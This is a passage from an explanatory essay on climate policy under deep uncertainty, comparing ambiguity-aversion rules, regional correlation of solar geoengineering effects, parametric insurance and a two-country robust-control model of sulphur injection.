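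In a later study, Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang quantified both effects using a smooth ambiguity model with three sources of ambiguity. The publisher's summary, KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), gives the results for an aversion coefficient of 10.

| Source of ambiguity | Best emission cut, relative to business as usual |
|---|---|
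| None | 51.49% |
| Climate sensitivity | 56.93% |
| Economic damage from warming | 54.11% |
| Cost of cutting emissions | 48.79% |

The cut changes by less than six percentage points in each case. These numbers are illustrations from a stylized model, so the direction of each change matters more than its exact size. Two sources of ambiguity have a stronger combined effect when they push the cut in the same direction, as climate sensitivity and damage do, and offset each other when they push in opposite directions, as damage and cost do. The best cut also depends on the planner's beliefs, not only on her aversion to ambiguity. It can fall sharply, or even to zero, if she thinks that others have overstated climate change or its damage.

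Millner and colleagues expect the effects that favour emissions cuts to outweigh those that oppose them. Even at the high end of the estimates they considered, aggressive cuts would cost about 10% of world output in present value, which they regard as small compared with the lasting catastrophe that a climate sensitivity above 6°C could bring. Expected utility therefore varies far more with climate sensitivity and damage than with the cost of cuts.

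### How large the effect is

Millner and colleagues measured the effect by putting 20 published probability distributions for climate sensitivity into DICE with equal weight. They compared business as usual with a policy designed to keep carbon dioxide at twice its pre-industrial level. They expressed the policy's benefit as the percentage change in the constant level of consumption that would give the same welfare.

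How much ambiguity aversion changes the value of the policy depends mostly on the damage function. In the standard version of DICE, where 5°C of warming costs 6.5% of output, it hardly changes the value. Weitzman's steeper function gives similar damage at 2.5°C but a 25% loss at 5°C. With that function and a utility discount rate of 0.1% a year, the policy is worth about 20% of consumption to an ambiguity-neutral planner and about 45% to a strongly averse one. Disagreement about high climate sensitivities matters under the steeper function because small differences in the chance of extreme warming lead to large differences in welfare.

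Millner and colleagues keep emission cuts on their original path whether the ambiguity disappears after 30 years or lasts forever, so neither policy in this comparison responds to new information. In *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, Jensen and Traeger instead let the planner learn about climate sensitivity from each year's temperature and adjust her policy. Their formula for the social cost of carbon adds a "pessimism" term, which shifts weight to bad outcomes as ŵₘ does above, and a "prudence" term, which usually makes the planner more willing to invest in a better future.

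Raising the coefficient of ambiguity aversion from 0 to 80 added less than $4 to the social cost of carbon in 2015 under DICE's standard damage function. Jensen and Traeger argue that earlier studies found larger effects partly because nobody in those studies' models responds when the climate turns out to be very sensitive. In their own model, too, the effect is much larger when the world is far from the best policy. When there is already a lot of carbon dioxide in the air and climate sensitivity is still very uncertain, ambiguity aversion raises the social cost of carbon by almost 150%.

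Jensen and Traeger's estimate of a small effect depends on two assumptions. They represent beliefs about climate sensitivity with a normal distribution, which gives little probability to extreme values, and they acknowledge that fatter tails could increase the effect. They also assume sensible future policy, which is optimistic here. SRM is most likely to be attractive in a world that has cut emissions too little, and they find large effects in that kind of world.

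Other economists find that the choice of rule matters more. Jensen and Traeger attribute some of the large effects in the literature to methods that amount to infinite ambiguity aversion. One of these is robust control, which guards against errors in the planner's model. In *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026) examine when and why greater concern about uncertainty leads to more proactive policy.

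Using minimax regret can also change the decision substantially. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 climate-economy models from published components, found the best emissions path for each, and tested every path in every model. The path with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the path that maximizes average welfare across the models. Its peak warming is between 1.8 and 2.6°C, depending on the model, while some other paths reach 5°C.

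Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon causes four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. The worst cases come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. The finding depends on which damage functions the researchers included, but not on a single extreme model, since choosing the path with the smallest *average* regret gives almost the same result until 2050.

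### What carries over to SRM

The reweighting of models applies unchanged to SRM because the algebra is not specific to emission cuts. The direction in which each source of ambiguity shifts the decision carries over only in part. In the example, if side effects are known to cause a loss of 3 and only climate damage is ambiguous, SRM narrows the possible losses from 10 or 2 to 8 or 4, so maxmin and the squared-loss rule both accept it. If instead the climate loss is known to be 6 and only side effects are ambiguous, SRM replaces a certain loss of 6 with a loss of 3 or 9, and both rules reject it. Ambiguity about side effects therefore affects the decision in the same way as ambiguity about the cost of emission cuts.

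The argument that the cost side is too small to matter does not carry over to SRM. Millner and colleagues could cite estimates of what aggressive emissions cuts would cost, but nobody has comparable estimates for SRM's side effects, and a termination shock could add to the harm. The lopsided regret that Rennels and colleagues found does not carry over either. A fair list of models would need to include both those in which warming permanently slows growth, which would increase the regret from not using SRM, and those in which a failed monsoon or a sudden stop to SRM does so, which would increase the regret from using it.

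Ambiguity about climate sensitivity probably favours SRM, because Ricke and colleagues' results suggest that SRM would prevent the most warming in the most sensitive climates, where welfare is lowest. A steep damage function would strengthen this effect, as it did for emission cuts. But the larger rainfall changes that remain in those climates under SRM would weaken it.

Cooling efficacy has no counterpart in the studies of emission cuts, and its effect can change sign. Suppose the world faces 3°C of warming, damage equals the square of the remaining warming, and efficacy is either 0.11 or 0.22°C of cooling per TgS injected per year. Welfare is lower in the low-efficacy model at both injection rates below.

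| Yearly injection | Benefit of one more TgS if efficacy is 0.11 | Benefit of one more TgS if efficacy is 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 TgS | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 12 TgS | 0.37 | 0.16 |

At 4 TgS, extra sulphur does less good in the low-efficacy model than it would if efficacy were higher, so ambiguity aversion favours injecting less. At 12 TgS, extra sulphur does more good in the low-efficacy model because so much warming remains, so ambiguity aversion favours injecting more. The effect changes direction at about 9 TgS. This analysis leaves out side effects, which would grow with the injection and could remove the reason to inject more.

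Emission cuts also have a simpler worst case. Heal and Millner describe a study by Woodward and Bishop that applied maxmin to DICE with an ordinary climate scenario and a catastrophic one. The best policy was to plan for the catastrophe and change course later if that scenario proved wrong. A planner considering SRM cannot always do this, because the worst model can depend on what she does. When severe climate damage and severe side effects occur in different models in the example, the worst model is the one with severe climate damage as long as the programme is below 80% of full size, and the one with severe side effects above that. Millner and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case because it requires that the ranking of the models never change, so the planner has to calculate the result for her own set of models.

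A researcher's choice of which unknowns to include can therefore determine the answer. *Climate engineering*, a two-country study, treats the side effects of SRM as deeply uncertain and finds that this uncertainty reduces deployment. The condition above predicts this result, since SRM does worst in the models where side effects are worst. A study that treated only climate damage as ambiguous would tend to find the opposite. In *Robust Solar Radiation Modification Strategy for Achieving Temperature Targets*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues take a more balanced approach, applying minimax regret to SRM with cooling efficacy, side effects and climate sensitivity all uncertain. Even then, a planner using maxmin or the smooth model would still need to know which values of the three occur together.

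## Correlated effects across regions

The losses compared so far were totals for the whole world. The same total can mean a small loss everywhere or a ruinous one in a few countries, and a planner may care which. The total is also more uncertain when a mistake about SRM affects every region than when surprises in different regions are independent, because independent surprises partly cancel out.

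### The residual climate response model

Greenhouse gases warm high latitudes more than the tropics, while evenly dimming the sun cools the tropics too much relative to the poles. Using enough SRM to restore the global average temperature therefore leaves the tropics slightly too cool and the far north slightly too warm. In 2012 Moreno-Cruz, Ricke and Keith built the residual climate response model to measure how much this mismatch matters. *Diverging Regional Climate Preferences and the Assessment of Solar Geoengineering* (Pfrommer 2018) describes and extends the model.

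Let aᵢ be the warming in region *i*, and bᵢ the cooling there from one unit of SRM, which is the amount that returns the global average temperature to its old level. With *g* units, the temperature change that remains in the region is aᵢ − g × bᵢ. The model assumes that damage rises with the square of this remainder, so total damage is

D(g) = Σ (aᵢ − g × bᵢ)²

Setting the slope of D to zero gives the best amount of SRM,

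g* = Σ aᵢbᵢ / Σ bᵢ²

and putting g* back into D gives the share of the damage that SRM removes,

(Σ aᵢbᵢ)² / (Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²) = cos²φ

Here φ is the angle between the warmings and the coolings, each treated as a vector with one component per region. SRM removes all the damage if the two patterns match (φ = 0) and none if they are at right angles.

For example, suppose a tropical region warms by 3°C, a northern one warms by 4°C, and one unit of SRM cools both by 3.5°C. The best amount is then one unit, which leaves the tropical region 0.5°C too cool and the northern one 0.5°C too warm. Total damage falls from 25 to 0.5, or by 98%.

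Pfrommer applied the model to 22 land regions, using the average of 13 climate models in an experiment that quadruples carbon dioxide and dims the sun to compensate. The angle was only 2.9°, so SRM removed 99.7% of the damage from temperature change. The regions' preferred amounts of SRM would also be fairly close, ranging from 0.93 units in Southeast Asia to 1.12 in northern Asia.

The 99.7% figure makes the result look better than it is, for two reasons. It is calculated from squared temperature changes, so remaining changes about 5% as large as the original ones count as only 0.3%. Pfrommer also averaged the climate models' results before comparing the patterns, which hides any disagreement between the models about a particular region.

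### What twelve climate models show

In *A multi-model assessment of regional climate disparities caused by solar geoengineering*, Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2014) examined 12 models separately and looked at rainfall as well as temperature. They used the same kind of experiment and the same 22 regions. For each model, they applied the Pareto criterion, increasing SRM from zero until any more would push at least one region further from its pre-industrial climate.

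The veto barely limits SRM when applied to temperature. In every model, all 22 regions keep moving closer to their pre-industrial temperature until SRM reaches at least 85% of the full amount. When applied to rainfall, the veto rules out any SRM in 11 of the 12 models, because even a little makes the change in rainfall worse in at least one region.

The models differ on where SRM would worsen rainfall. In nine of the regions, at least one model shows rainfall moving further from its old level with any amount of SRM, but in no region do all 12 models show this. A planner who trusted these models could be fairly sure that SRM would worsen rainfall in some region, but could not tell which one.

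Kravitz and colleagues also combined temperature and rainfall in one measure, after dividing each change by its normal year-to-year variation. With equal weights, the Pareto criterion allows between 86% and 96% of full SRM, depending on the model. However, temperature varies much less from year to year than rainfall does, so on this scale the temperature changes are about ten times as large as the rainfall changes. Rainfall barely affects the result unless it gets nearly all the weight.

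Later authors drew different conclusions from the paper, as Kravitz and Sikka point out in *Conducting more inclusive solar geoengineering research* (2021). Winickoff and others cited it for the claim that a moderate amount of SRM would benefit everyone. Keith and Irvine cited it for the claim that effects on rainfall would be mixed, with winners and losers, and Heutel and others cited it for a combination of the two. Kravitz and Sikka consider each claim consistent with current knowledge, but think the claims have different political implications.

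The claim that everyone benefits requires the most assumptions. It holds only under the combined measure, which gives rainfall little weight, and only if any move towards the pre-industrial climate counts as a benefit. A farming region that depends on a short rainy season could reasonably reject both assumptions.

All these results come from simulating an evenly dimmed sun, which only approximates stratospheric aerosol injection. Regional evidence on injection itself is thinner. *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection* (Zarakas, Chay and colleagues, 2026) describes detailed regional projections that the research group CarbonPlan published in September 2026. The projections come from two climate models and two statistical methods for turning coarse model output into local detail. Zarakas and colleagues included two methods partly because the conversion adds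 its own uncertainty. Both methods use past weather to relate large-scale patterns to local ones, and the past record includes almost no weather under a sulphate layer.

### Regions that want different climates

Heyen and others objected in 2015 that a region may not prefer its old climate, which motivated Pfrommer's extension of the model. He cites evidence that crop yields, hours worked and economic output are highest at moderate temperatures, so cold countries might welcome some warming and hot ones might prefer a climate cooler than their old one.

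In the two-region example, if the northern region prefers to be 1°C warmer than it used to be, it wants 3°C of cooling, the same as the tropical region, and SRM can satisfy both perfectly. If it prefers to be 3°C warmer, it wants only 1°C of cooling. The best compromise is then 2°C of cooling, which leaves each region 1°C away from what it wants and removes 80% of the damage instead of 98%.

Pfrommer's calculations for 22 regions follow the same pattern. In one scenario, people in high-latitude regions want a warmer climate than before, and people in tropical regions want a climate cooler by the same amount. If the desired change is small, the damage remaining after SRM is lower than in the standard case. It becomes higher once the desired change exceeds about 13% of average warming, or roughly 0.5°C in a world that has warmed by 4°C. If the desired change is 2°C, the remaining damage is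 40 times as large as in the standard case, although SRM still removes 92% of the total. If the desired change is 4°C, SRM removes 73%, or 57% in a second scenario where people in more northern regions want warmth.

The best amount of SRM changes much less, from 1.03 units to 1.16 in the first scenario and to 0.96 in the second, even with the strongest wishes. A planner who minimizes the sum of damages could therefore choose almost the same programme whether regions agree or many of them object to it.

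### Gains and losses by country

Economists can estimate how each country's income has responded to past weather instead of guessing what climate it wants. Harding, Ricke and colleagues (2020) did this with 11 statistical models in *Climate econometric models indicate solar geoengineering would reduce inter-country income inequality*, and applied the models to a future with very high emissions. In their main model, 43% of countries are poorer in 2100 than in 2010 if SRM is not used, but none are if SRM holds the global temperature at its present level.

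In all 11 models, SRM reduces income inequality between countries, mainly because poor countries tend to be hot and gain most from cooling. The size of the gains and the countries that lose differ between models. Using SRM to cool the planet well below its present temperature would reduce inequality further, but not every country would benefit. In the main model, income per person in Mongolia, which is cold and poor, would fall from $860 in 2010 to $316 in 2100.

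*Regional Economic Impacts and Emission Responses under Solar Radiation Modification* (Bjordal, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports a similar pattern using a different method. It links a climate model to an economic one, so that people in the model change their saving and energy use when SRM begins. With 1% less sunlight, income per person is higher than without SRM in most countries and lower in a few. Low-income countries tend to gain most. Emissions also rise, and the estimates may leave out some of the resulting harm.

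These economic results hardly test the finding that SRM worsens rainfall somewhere, so they do not contradict it. Bjordal, Van Dijk and colleagues (2026) report in a conference abstract on the same linked model, *Can Solar Radiation Management Reduce Economic Inequality*, that the climate model passes only temperatures to the economic one. A drought caused by SRM would therefore do no direct economic damage in the linked model. Harding and colleagues did include rainfall in many of their statistical models, but only temperature had a statistically significant effect in all of them.

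In each of these calculations, the gains of many countries also depend on the same estimated link between temperature and income. If that link is wrong, the estimates are wrong for many countries at once.

### Why pooling regions may not reduce uncertainty

Suppose the effect of SRM in each of *n* regions has the same standard deviation σ, and the effects in any two regions have correlation ρ. (In the section on climate damage and side effects, ρ linked two kinds of harm. Here it links the same kind of effect in different places.) The variance of the average effect is the sum of *n* variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

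[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The standard deviation of the average is the square root,

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

The table gives its value as a multiple of σ.

| Number of regions | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

If effects in 20 regions are independent, most of the surprises cancel, and the average effect is less than a quarter as uncertain as the effect in a single region. If the correlation between regions is 0.5, the average is almost three-quarters as uncertain as a single region. Adding regions then helps very little, because the standard deviation of the average can't fall below σ√ρ, where σ is the standard deviation for one region and ρ is the correlation.

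The floor comes from errors that the regions share. Averaging across regions does not reduce these errors, just as averaging across climate models does not reduce an error common to all of them. If the correlation ρ is positive, the shared part of each region's surprise has variance ρσ², and averaging shrinks only the remaining (1 − ρ)σ².

Twelve models and 22 regions yield 264 regional results, but the strength of this evidence depends on how correlated their errors are. If the errors were independent, each with standard deviation σ, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.06σ. If half the variance came from one error common to every model and region, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.71σ, more than eleven times as large.

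The correlation ρ depends on what goes wrong. If the droplets reflect less sunlight than expected, every region gets less cooling, and if the flights stop, every region warms quickly. These failures produce a high ρ. A shift in a tropical rain belt reduces rain in some regions and increases it in others, which produces a low or even negative ρ. If every pair among 20 regions has the same correlation, ρ cannot be below −1/19, or about −0.05, because the variance of the regions' average would then be negative.

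### Insurance and compensation

Insurance also works by pooling risks. In *Multilateral parametric climate risk insurance*, Horton and Keith (2019) suggest that countries in favour of SRM could offer cheap insurance to countries that object to it. The insurance would be parametric: it would pay a fixed amount when a measurement such as rainfall crossed an agreed threshold, so nobody would have to prove that SRM caused a drought. In return, the insured countries would promise not to obstruct deployment.

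The proposal would cleverly discount premiums to reflect the lower climate risk that supporters expect with SRM. Countries that support SRM would cover any additional costs, so they would have a strong reason to pay for research first. Similar insurance pools that don't involve SRM already exist in the Caribbean, Africa and the Pacific. Together they had 59 member states by 2019, and the Caribbean pool paid out $61.4 million in 2017.

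A pool for SRM would need much larger reserves if the harms were correlated. Suppose it covers 20 regions, each with an expected payout of $1 billion a year and a standard deviation of $1 billion. To cover the expected total plus two standard deviations, the pool needs about $29 billion if payouts are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and $49 billion if the correlation between each pair of regions is 0.5 (ρ = 0.5). Existing pools can pass some of their risk to private reinsurers, who also hold unrelated risks elsewhere. A failure of SRM would affect every part of the world, so reinsurers could not find unrelated risks in other regions to offset it.

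An error common to all the climate models would also make the premiums wrong. If the models overstate the benefit of SRM everywhere, the pool charges too little in every country, and selling more policies increases the shortfall. Horton and Keith describe the worst case for the supporters as a failed deployment plus the cost of the insurance. If SRM failed everywhere, the supporters would owe the most when their own climate was also worse than they had planned for.

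Compensation works better when some countries gain and others lose. If a rain belt moves, for example, the countries that gain could in principle pay those that lose. A fund could therefore be well suited to regional rainfall changes but unable to cope with a sudden stop, when cooling fails everywhere and no country has gains to share. It could also miss harms that it does not measure. A fund that bases payments on a rainfall index would pay nothing for damage to the ozone layer.

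Horton, Lefale and Keith revised the proposal in a later paper, *Parametric Insurance for Solar Geoengineering*, after studying the Pacific pool. They now expect the main bargaining to be among developed countries rather than between developed and developing ones. They see a weakness in this version too, because it assumes developed countries broadly support climate insurance for the developing world.

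### When the correlation is unknown

So far we have assumed that ρ is known. An adviser on SRM would probably have only a range for it, because nobody knows to what extent regional surprises share a common cause. Economists have studied this kind of ambiguity mostly with urns and investments.

*Ambiguous Correlation* (Epstein and Halevy, 2017) presents a variant of Ellsberg's experiment with two urns. Each urn holds two balls that may be red or black, and you know nothing else about either urn. Someone draws one ball from each. You can bet on the colour of the ball from a single urn, or on whether the two balls have the same colour.

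Some people prefer betting on red from one urn to betting on "same", and also prefer betting on black from that urn to betting on "different". No set of probabilities can explain both choices. They would require

P(red) > P(same) and P(black) > P(different)

but each side adds up to 1, so adding the two inequalities gives 1 > 1. What these people seem to dislike is not knowing how the urns are related, which affects only the bets on both urns.

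Epstein and Halevy tested this on students in Vancouver, with prizes of about $25. Among 129 who chose between pairs of bets, 19% clearly preferred the single urn in this way and 8% clearly preferred betting on both urns. Among another 74 who stated how much each bet was worth to them, the shares were 34% and 24%. Some participants were therefore averse to an unknown correlation, but far from all. This aversion is also partly separate from ordinary ambiguity aversion, since many who showed it did not make Ellsberg's choices.

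The closest parallel to SRM is their example of an investor choosing shares. She has a model of the common causes that move share prices, but suspects that it leaves some out. She cannot say how the missing causes link the shares, so she may see little benefit in diversifying. Similarly, a planner may suspect that climate models omit a process that matters in every region, without knowing what it is.

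The standard deviation of the effect in a single region is σ whatever the correlation ρ between regions, so ambiguity about ρ does not matter for one region. It matters more as the number of regions grows. If ρ lies between 0 and 0.5, the standard deviation of the average effect lies between 0.22σ and 0.72σ for 20 regions, and between 0.10σ and 0.71σ for 100. For a cautious planner who assumes the highest correlation, the extra 80 regions therefore barely reduce the standard deviation.

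The same problem arises when combining the climate models. *Combining forecasts in the presence of ambiguity over correlation structures* studies decision-makers who understand each source of information separately but not how the sources are correlated. They end up with a set of possible predictions instead of one. For SRM, this would mean reporting a range of averages for the 12 models, whose width would depend on how much error the models might share.

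### Losing together or losing unequally

A high correlation is bad news for a planner who fears a worldwide loss, but not for one who fears large gaps between regions. In the example with equal spreads, and with the same expected effect everywhere, the two concerns add up to a constant:

variance of the world average + expected variance between regions = σ²

If the side effect in each of 20 regions has variance σ² and every pair of regions has correlation ρ, then at ρ = 0 the average across regions has variance 0.05σ² and each region's deviation from that average has variance 0.95σ². At ρ = 0.5, these variances are about 0.53σ² and 0.47σ². The total is the same, but with higher correlation more of the uncertainty is about whether all regions will be harmed together, and less is about which ones will be.

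Welfare economists disagree about whether it is worse for regions to get the same result or opposite results. The table compares these cases for two regions that each have an even chance of a utility of 9 or 1. It judges them in five ways, using a square root wherever a rule includes aversion to inequality or risk.

| What the planner maximizes | Same result | Opposite results |
|---|---|---|
| Expected average utility (utilitarian) | 5 | 5 |
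| Average of √(each region's expected utility) (ex-ante egalitarian) | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Expected average of √(utility) (ex-post egalitarian) | 2 | 2 |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 5 | 4 |
| Expected √(average utility) (catastrophe-averse) | 2 | 2.24 |

Each row has its own scale, so values are comparable only within a row. The first three rules don't depend on correlation, because each uses one region's prospects at a time. The last two rank the cases in opposite orders.

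The economist Marc Fleurbaey defends the equally distributed equivalent. This is the utility that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution. With the square root, utilities of 9 and 1 are worth ((3 + 1)/2)² = 4 to each region. The planner calculates this figure for every state of the world and then takes the expected value:

Σ p(s) × e(s), where e(s) = f⁻¹(average of f(uᵢ))

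Here uᵢ is the utility of region *i* in state *s*, and the curvature of *f* expresses the planner's aversion to inequality.

In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) argues for this rule by showing the flaws in the others. Utilitarians ignore inequality altogether. To show the problem with ex-ante egalitarianism, he imagines a change in climate that will either help high latitudes and harm low ones or do the reverse. In both cases, the distribution of well-being will be much worse than before. If everyone's expected utility stays the same, an ex-ante egalitarian must call the change harmless while knowing that its result will be bad.

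Fleurbaey objects to how ex-post egalitarians treat risks that everyone shares. In the two-region example, both regions would prefer the common gamble, worth 5 on average, to a certain 4.5. An ex-post egalitarian chooses the certain 4.5 because √4.5 is about 2.12, while the gamble scores 2. She overrules both regions even though the gamble creates no inequality. Fleurbaey's rule accepts the gamble.

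A planner who most fears a worldwide catastrophe would reject Fleurbaey's ranking. Fleurbaey replies that this fear may really be about later generations, whose existence a catastrophe could threaten, and that the planner should count those generations directly. He also cites Ralph Keeney's point that avoiding catastrophes means concentrating risk on some people, which is unfair to them.

This reply is sound only if the utilities already include everything that matters. When all regions lose together, none can help the others, so the common bad result may be worse than the 1 in the table. Compensation also weakens the case against unequal results. If the luckier region gave the other enough for both to reach 5, Fleurbaey's rule would be indifferent between the two cases. Every rule has some difficulty, however. According to Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014), anyone who wants to give the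 worst-off more priority than the standard axioms allow must choose between irrationality and paternalism.

### What ambiguity aversion implies

Fleurbaey assumes a planner who knows the probabilities, and Epstein and Halevy do not discuss the climate. No published study seems to have combined ambiguity aversion with correlated regional effects of SRM, so applying these ideas to deployment is an inference.

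Suppose 20 regions face the same uncertain climate loss, with a variance of 4. SRM halves the loss, which lowers its variance to 1, and adds a side effect with a variance of 4 in each region. The side effects are independent of the climate loss and have correlation ρ between regions. The expected total loss is the same with or without SRM.

| | Variance of the world average | Expected variance between regions |
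|---|---|---|
| No SRM | 4 | 0 |
| SRM, ρ = 0 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| SRM, ρ = 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| SRM, ρ = 0.8 | 4.2 | 0.8 |

A planner who wants to avoid a worldwide loss assumes the highest correlation between regional side effects (ρ) that she cannot rule out. She accepts SRM if that value is below about 0.74 and rejects it if it is higher. Climate sensitivity is also uncertain, and if it is high, every region warms more. SRM can help her because it replaces part of this shared risk with side effects that may differ from place to place.

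A planner who wants to avoid gaps between regions assumes the lowest ρ instead. She rejects SRM in this example, but only because the example assumes there are no gaps without it. Harding and colleagues found that warming would increase inequality between countries. If warming created gaps with a variance of *v*, and SRM halved them, with the remaining gaps independent of its side effects, the variance between regions would be *v* without SRM and *v*/4 + 3.8 with it at ρ = 0. She too would then accept SRM if *v* were above about 5.1.

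The two planners therefore need different evidence. The planner who fears gaps mainly needs to know whether SRM would reduce existing inequality by more than its rainfall changes add to it, and the economic studies that report lower inequality contain little about rainfall. The planner who fears a common loss needs to know how likely cooling is to fail everywhere or the flights are to stop, because those are the failures that raise ρ towards 1.

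## Robust control and countries with different doubts

A planner may suspect that every model on her list leaves something out, a problem economists call *misspecification*. Robust control is one way to guard against it. Engineers developed the method to keep machines stable when the equations describing them were slightly wrong, and the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted it to policy. Its application to SRM involves two countries, so it also raises the question of what happens when a cautious country cannot stop a confident one from injecting sulphur.

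### A game against an imagined opponent

The planner starts with one model, the benchmark, and imagines an opponent who distorts it to hurt her. The opponent incurs a penalty for each distortion, and larger distortions carry larger penalties. The planner chooses the policy that does best against him, which protects her against the errors in the benchmark that would do the most harm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world has 10 units of warming to offset, and each unit left in place causes a loss of 7. Offsetting *g* units with SRM costs g²/2 to carry out, and the benchmark model puts the side effects at 3 per unit. The opponent can raise the side effects to 3 + h per unit, but must pay the planner θh²/2, where θ sets the price. Her welfare is then

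−7(10 − g) − (3 + h)g − g²/2 + θh²/2

The opponent minimizes this by choosing *h* = g/θ. He distorts the model more when the planner uses more SRM, because each extra unit of side effects then does more harm, and when θ is low, because the penalty for distortion is then small. The planner's best reply is g = 4θ/(1 + θ).

| θ | Side effects per unit that she plans for | SRM she uses |
|---|---|---|
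| Infinite (no doubt) | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 6 | 1 |

A low θ therefore means strong doubt about the benchmark. Readers can use the middle column to judge whether a given θ is reasonable. For example, at θ = 1/3, the planner acts as if certain that side effects are twice as bad as the benchmark predicts.

Instead of setting a penalty on distortion, the planner can limit the total distortion. Robust control then amounts to maxmin expected utility over all models within a certain distance of the benchmark. The usual measure of distance is relative entropy, which is small when two models are hard to distinguish using data. An economist with decades of statistics can use it to exclude distortions that would have been visible in the data. Nobody has data from years of continuous injection, so for SRM's side effects the choice of θ is largely a matter of judgement.

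### Two countries that doubt the side effects

Manoussi, Xepapadeas and Emmerling (2018), in *Climate engineering under deep uncertainty*, put this opponent into a model of two countries that each choose their emissions and injections over time. If *E* is the countries' total emissions and *Z* their total injection in TgS, the temperature *T* changes at the rate

dT/dt = λE − fZ − δT

Here λ is the warming from each unit of emissions, *f* is the cooling from each TgS, and δT represents heat escaping to space. The equation links warming directly to emissions and leaves out the movement of carbon between air and oceans, which makes the model easier to solve.

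The side effects cost each country ζuZ, where ζ converts the loss into dollars and *u* is the damage per TgS. This damage changes over time:

du = (ηZ − mu + σh)dt + σdW

Injections make each additional TgS more harmful (ηZ), while society and nature gradually adapt (−mu). The term σdW adds random shocks with known odds. The opponent acts through σh, which could represent misjudged damage, a wrong estimate of how long sulphur stays aloft, or a feedback missing from the benchmark. Without shocks or an opponent, *u* settles at ηZ/m, so the loss from side effects rises with the square of the injection.

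Each country chooses its emissions and SRM to maximize, and the opponent chooses *h* to minimize, the expected discounted sum of

benefit of emissions − cost of SRM − climate damage − side-effect loss + θh²/2

Let *V* be the welfare the country can achieve, and let V_u and V_T be its change when *u* or *T* rises slightly. Both are negative. The terms that involve *h* are σhV_u + θh²/2, and they are lowest at

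h* = −σV_u/θ

The opponent therefore always pushes side-effect damage up, and he pushes harder if θ is low or if the damage matters more to welfare. If the countries cooperate, the best injection for each is

z = (ηV_u − 2ζu − fV_T)/β

where β is the slope of the marginal cost of SRM, and *V* is now the two countries' joint welfare. The first term is the harm from making future injections more damaging, and the second is the present side-effect loss in both countries. Both reduce SRM. The third term is the value of the cooling, which is positive because V_T is negative.

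### Less SRM and lower emissions

Without any doubt about the model, the countries settle at these levels:

| | With cooperation | Without cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| SRM per country (TgS a year) | 1.99 | 2.42 |
| Emissions per country (billion tonnes a year) | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| Global average temperature (°C) | 14.7 | 15.5 |

Countries that don't cooperate emit more and use more SRM because each ignores the harm it does to the other. As θ falls from 10 towards zero, both SRM and emissions fall, with or without cooperation. Above 10, changing θ makes almost no difference. The fall in emissions makes sense because a country that expects to use less SRM must live with more of the warming its emissions cause.

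As doubt grows, SRM falls faster without cooperation than with it, so the gap between the two columns shrinks. Manoussi and colleagues conclude that accounting for deep uncertainty could bring the behaviour of rival countries closer to that of cooperating ones.

The directions of these effects are more reliable than their sizes. With the published parameters, 1 TgS a year would eventually cool the planet by f/δ = 0.5/0.18, or about 2.8°C, more than ten times the cooling in the G6-1.5K-SAI simulations. Without cooperation, side effects cost about 15% of world output. This is roughly 3% per TgS, about fifteen times the highest value of *d* that Meier and Traeger derived from earlier studies. Some of the results also do not fit the equations. For the emissions and injections without cooperation, the temperature equation gives about 19.6°C instead of the reported 15.5°C.

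The model also has a "breakdown point", a value of θ below which Manoussi and colleagues find no robust policy. They argue that the opponent can then make welfare infinitely bad whatever the planner does. The breakdown point is βσ²/(2η²) with cooperation and βσ²/η² without it. They report values of about 0.11 and 0.22, but their table of parameters gives 0.011 and 0.022. The smaller values are probably right, because the paper also shows results without cooperation for θ = 0.07 and 0.2, which should not exist if the breakdown point were 0.22.

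On either set of figures, the limit is twice as high without cooperation, so at some levels of doubt only cooperating countries have a robust policy. But it is hard to see why cooperating planners should ever lack one, because if they inject nothing, *Z* is zero and the opponent has no side-effect loss to increase. The breakdown may therefore come more from how the model is solved than from a real limit on caution.

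### When one country is more confident

The two countries may not be equally doubtful. Manoussi and colleagues keep θ at 1 in the first country and vary it in the second. When the second country's θ is 0.2 or 0.07, it uses far less SRM than the first, and when its θ is above 1, it uses more. Total SRM also tends to be higher when the countries' levels of doubt differ than when they are the same.

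The invented example shows why. Let two countries share that world, each suffering the full losses from warming and side effects but paying only for its own SRM. If total SRM is *G*, country *i* chooses

gᵢ = 4 − G/θᵢ

With θ = 1 in both countries, each uses 1.33 units of SRM, for a total of 2.67. If the first country loses its doubts, it uses 4 units and the second uses none. The second country is as cautious as before, but it now faces 50% more SRM.

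The first country may be confident because it has better evidence, or only because its scientists trust their model more. Either way, deployment depends mostly on the least worried government, so an adviser who persuades one government to be careful may achieve little.

Cooperation changes this by pooling the countries' doubts. The opponent can choose only one distortion and faces a penalty for it from both countries, so the two values of θ add up. Manoussi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a very doubtful country can find a robust policy by cooperating with a more confident one. The doubtful country might disagree, since the joint policy gives its worries less weight than its own policy would.

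### Doubt about side effects alone

Manoussi and colleagues let the opponent distort only the side effects of SRM, not the climate's sensitivity or the damage from warming. As with the other rules for ambiguity, that choice almost guarantees a result of lower deployment.

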